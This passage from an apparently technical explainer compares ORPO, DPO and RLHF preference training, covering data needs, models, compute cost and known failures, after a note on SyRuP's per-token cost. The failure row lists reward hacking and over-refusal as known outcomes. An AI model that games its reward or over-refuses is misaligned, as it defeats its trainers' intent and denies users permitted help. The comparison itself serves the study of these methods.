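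SyRuP takes 2.18 times as long per token as ordinary generation, mainly because the model has to run a second time with the neutral prompt. The reward head alone adds only 4%. The developer trains on pairs only once, so that method uses less total compute for a product with many users.

### Costs and failures side by side

The table describes the usual form of each method. Online versions of ORPO and DPO would need new replies and labels during training.

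| | ORPO | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Preference pairs; can start from a base model | Preference pairs, usually after SFT | Prompts, plus pairs to train a reward model, or a judge or code checks in its place |
| Models needed in training | The model itself | The model and a frozen copy, or the copy's stored probabilities | The model, usually a frozen copy and a source of rewards; PPO adds a network that estimates expected reward |
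| Main computing cost | Two forward passes per pair, plus the update | Four forward passes per pair, plus the update | Writing and scoring new replies throughout training |
| Learns from its own current replies | No | No | Yes |
| Known failures | Little gain in one test on a finished chat model; weak signal for rules that affect few words; good replies can become less likely at high $\lambda$ | Both replies can become less likely; over-refusal; can go the wrong way if the data compares the wrong replies too often | Reward hacking; unstable training; over-refusal; loss of chat quality when the reward is too narrow |
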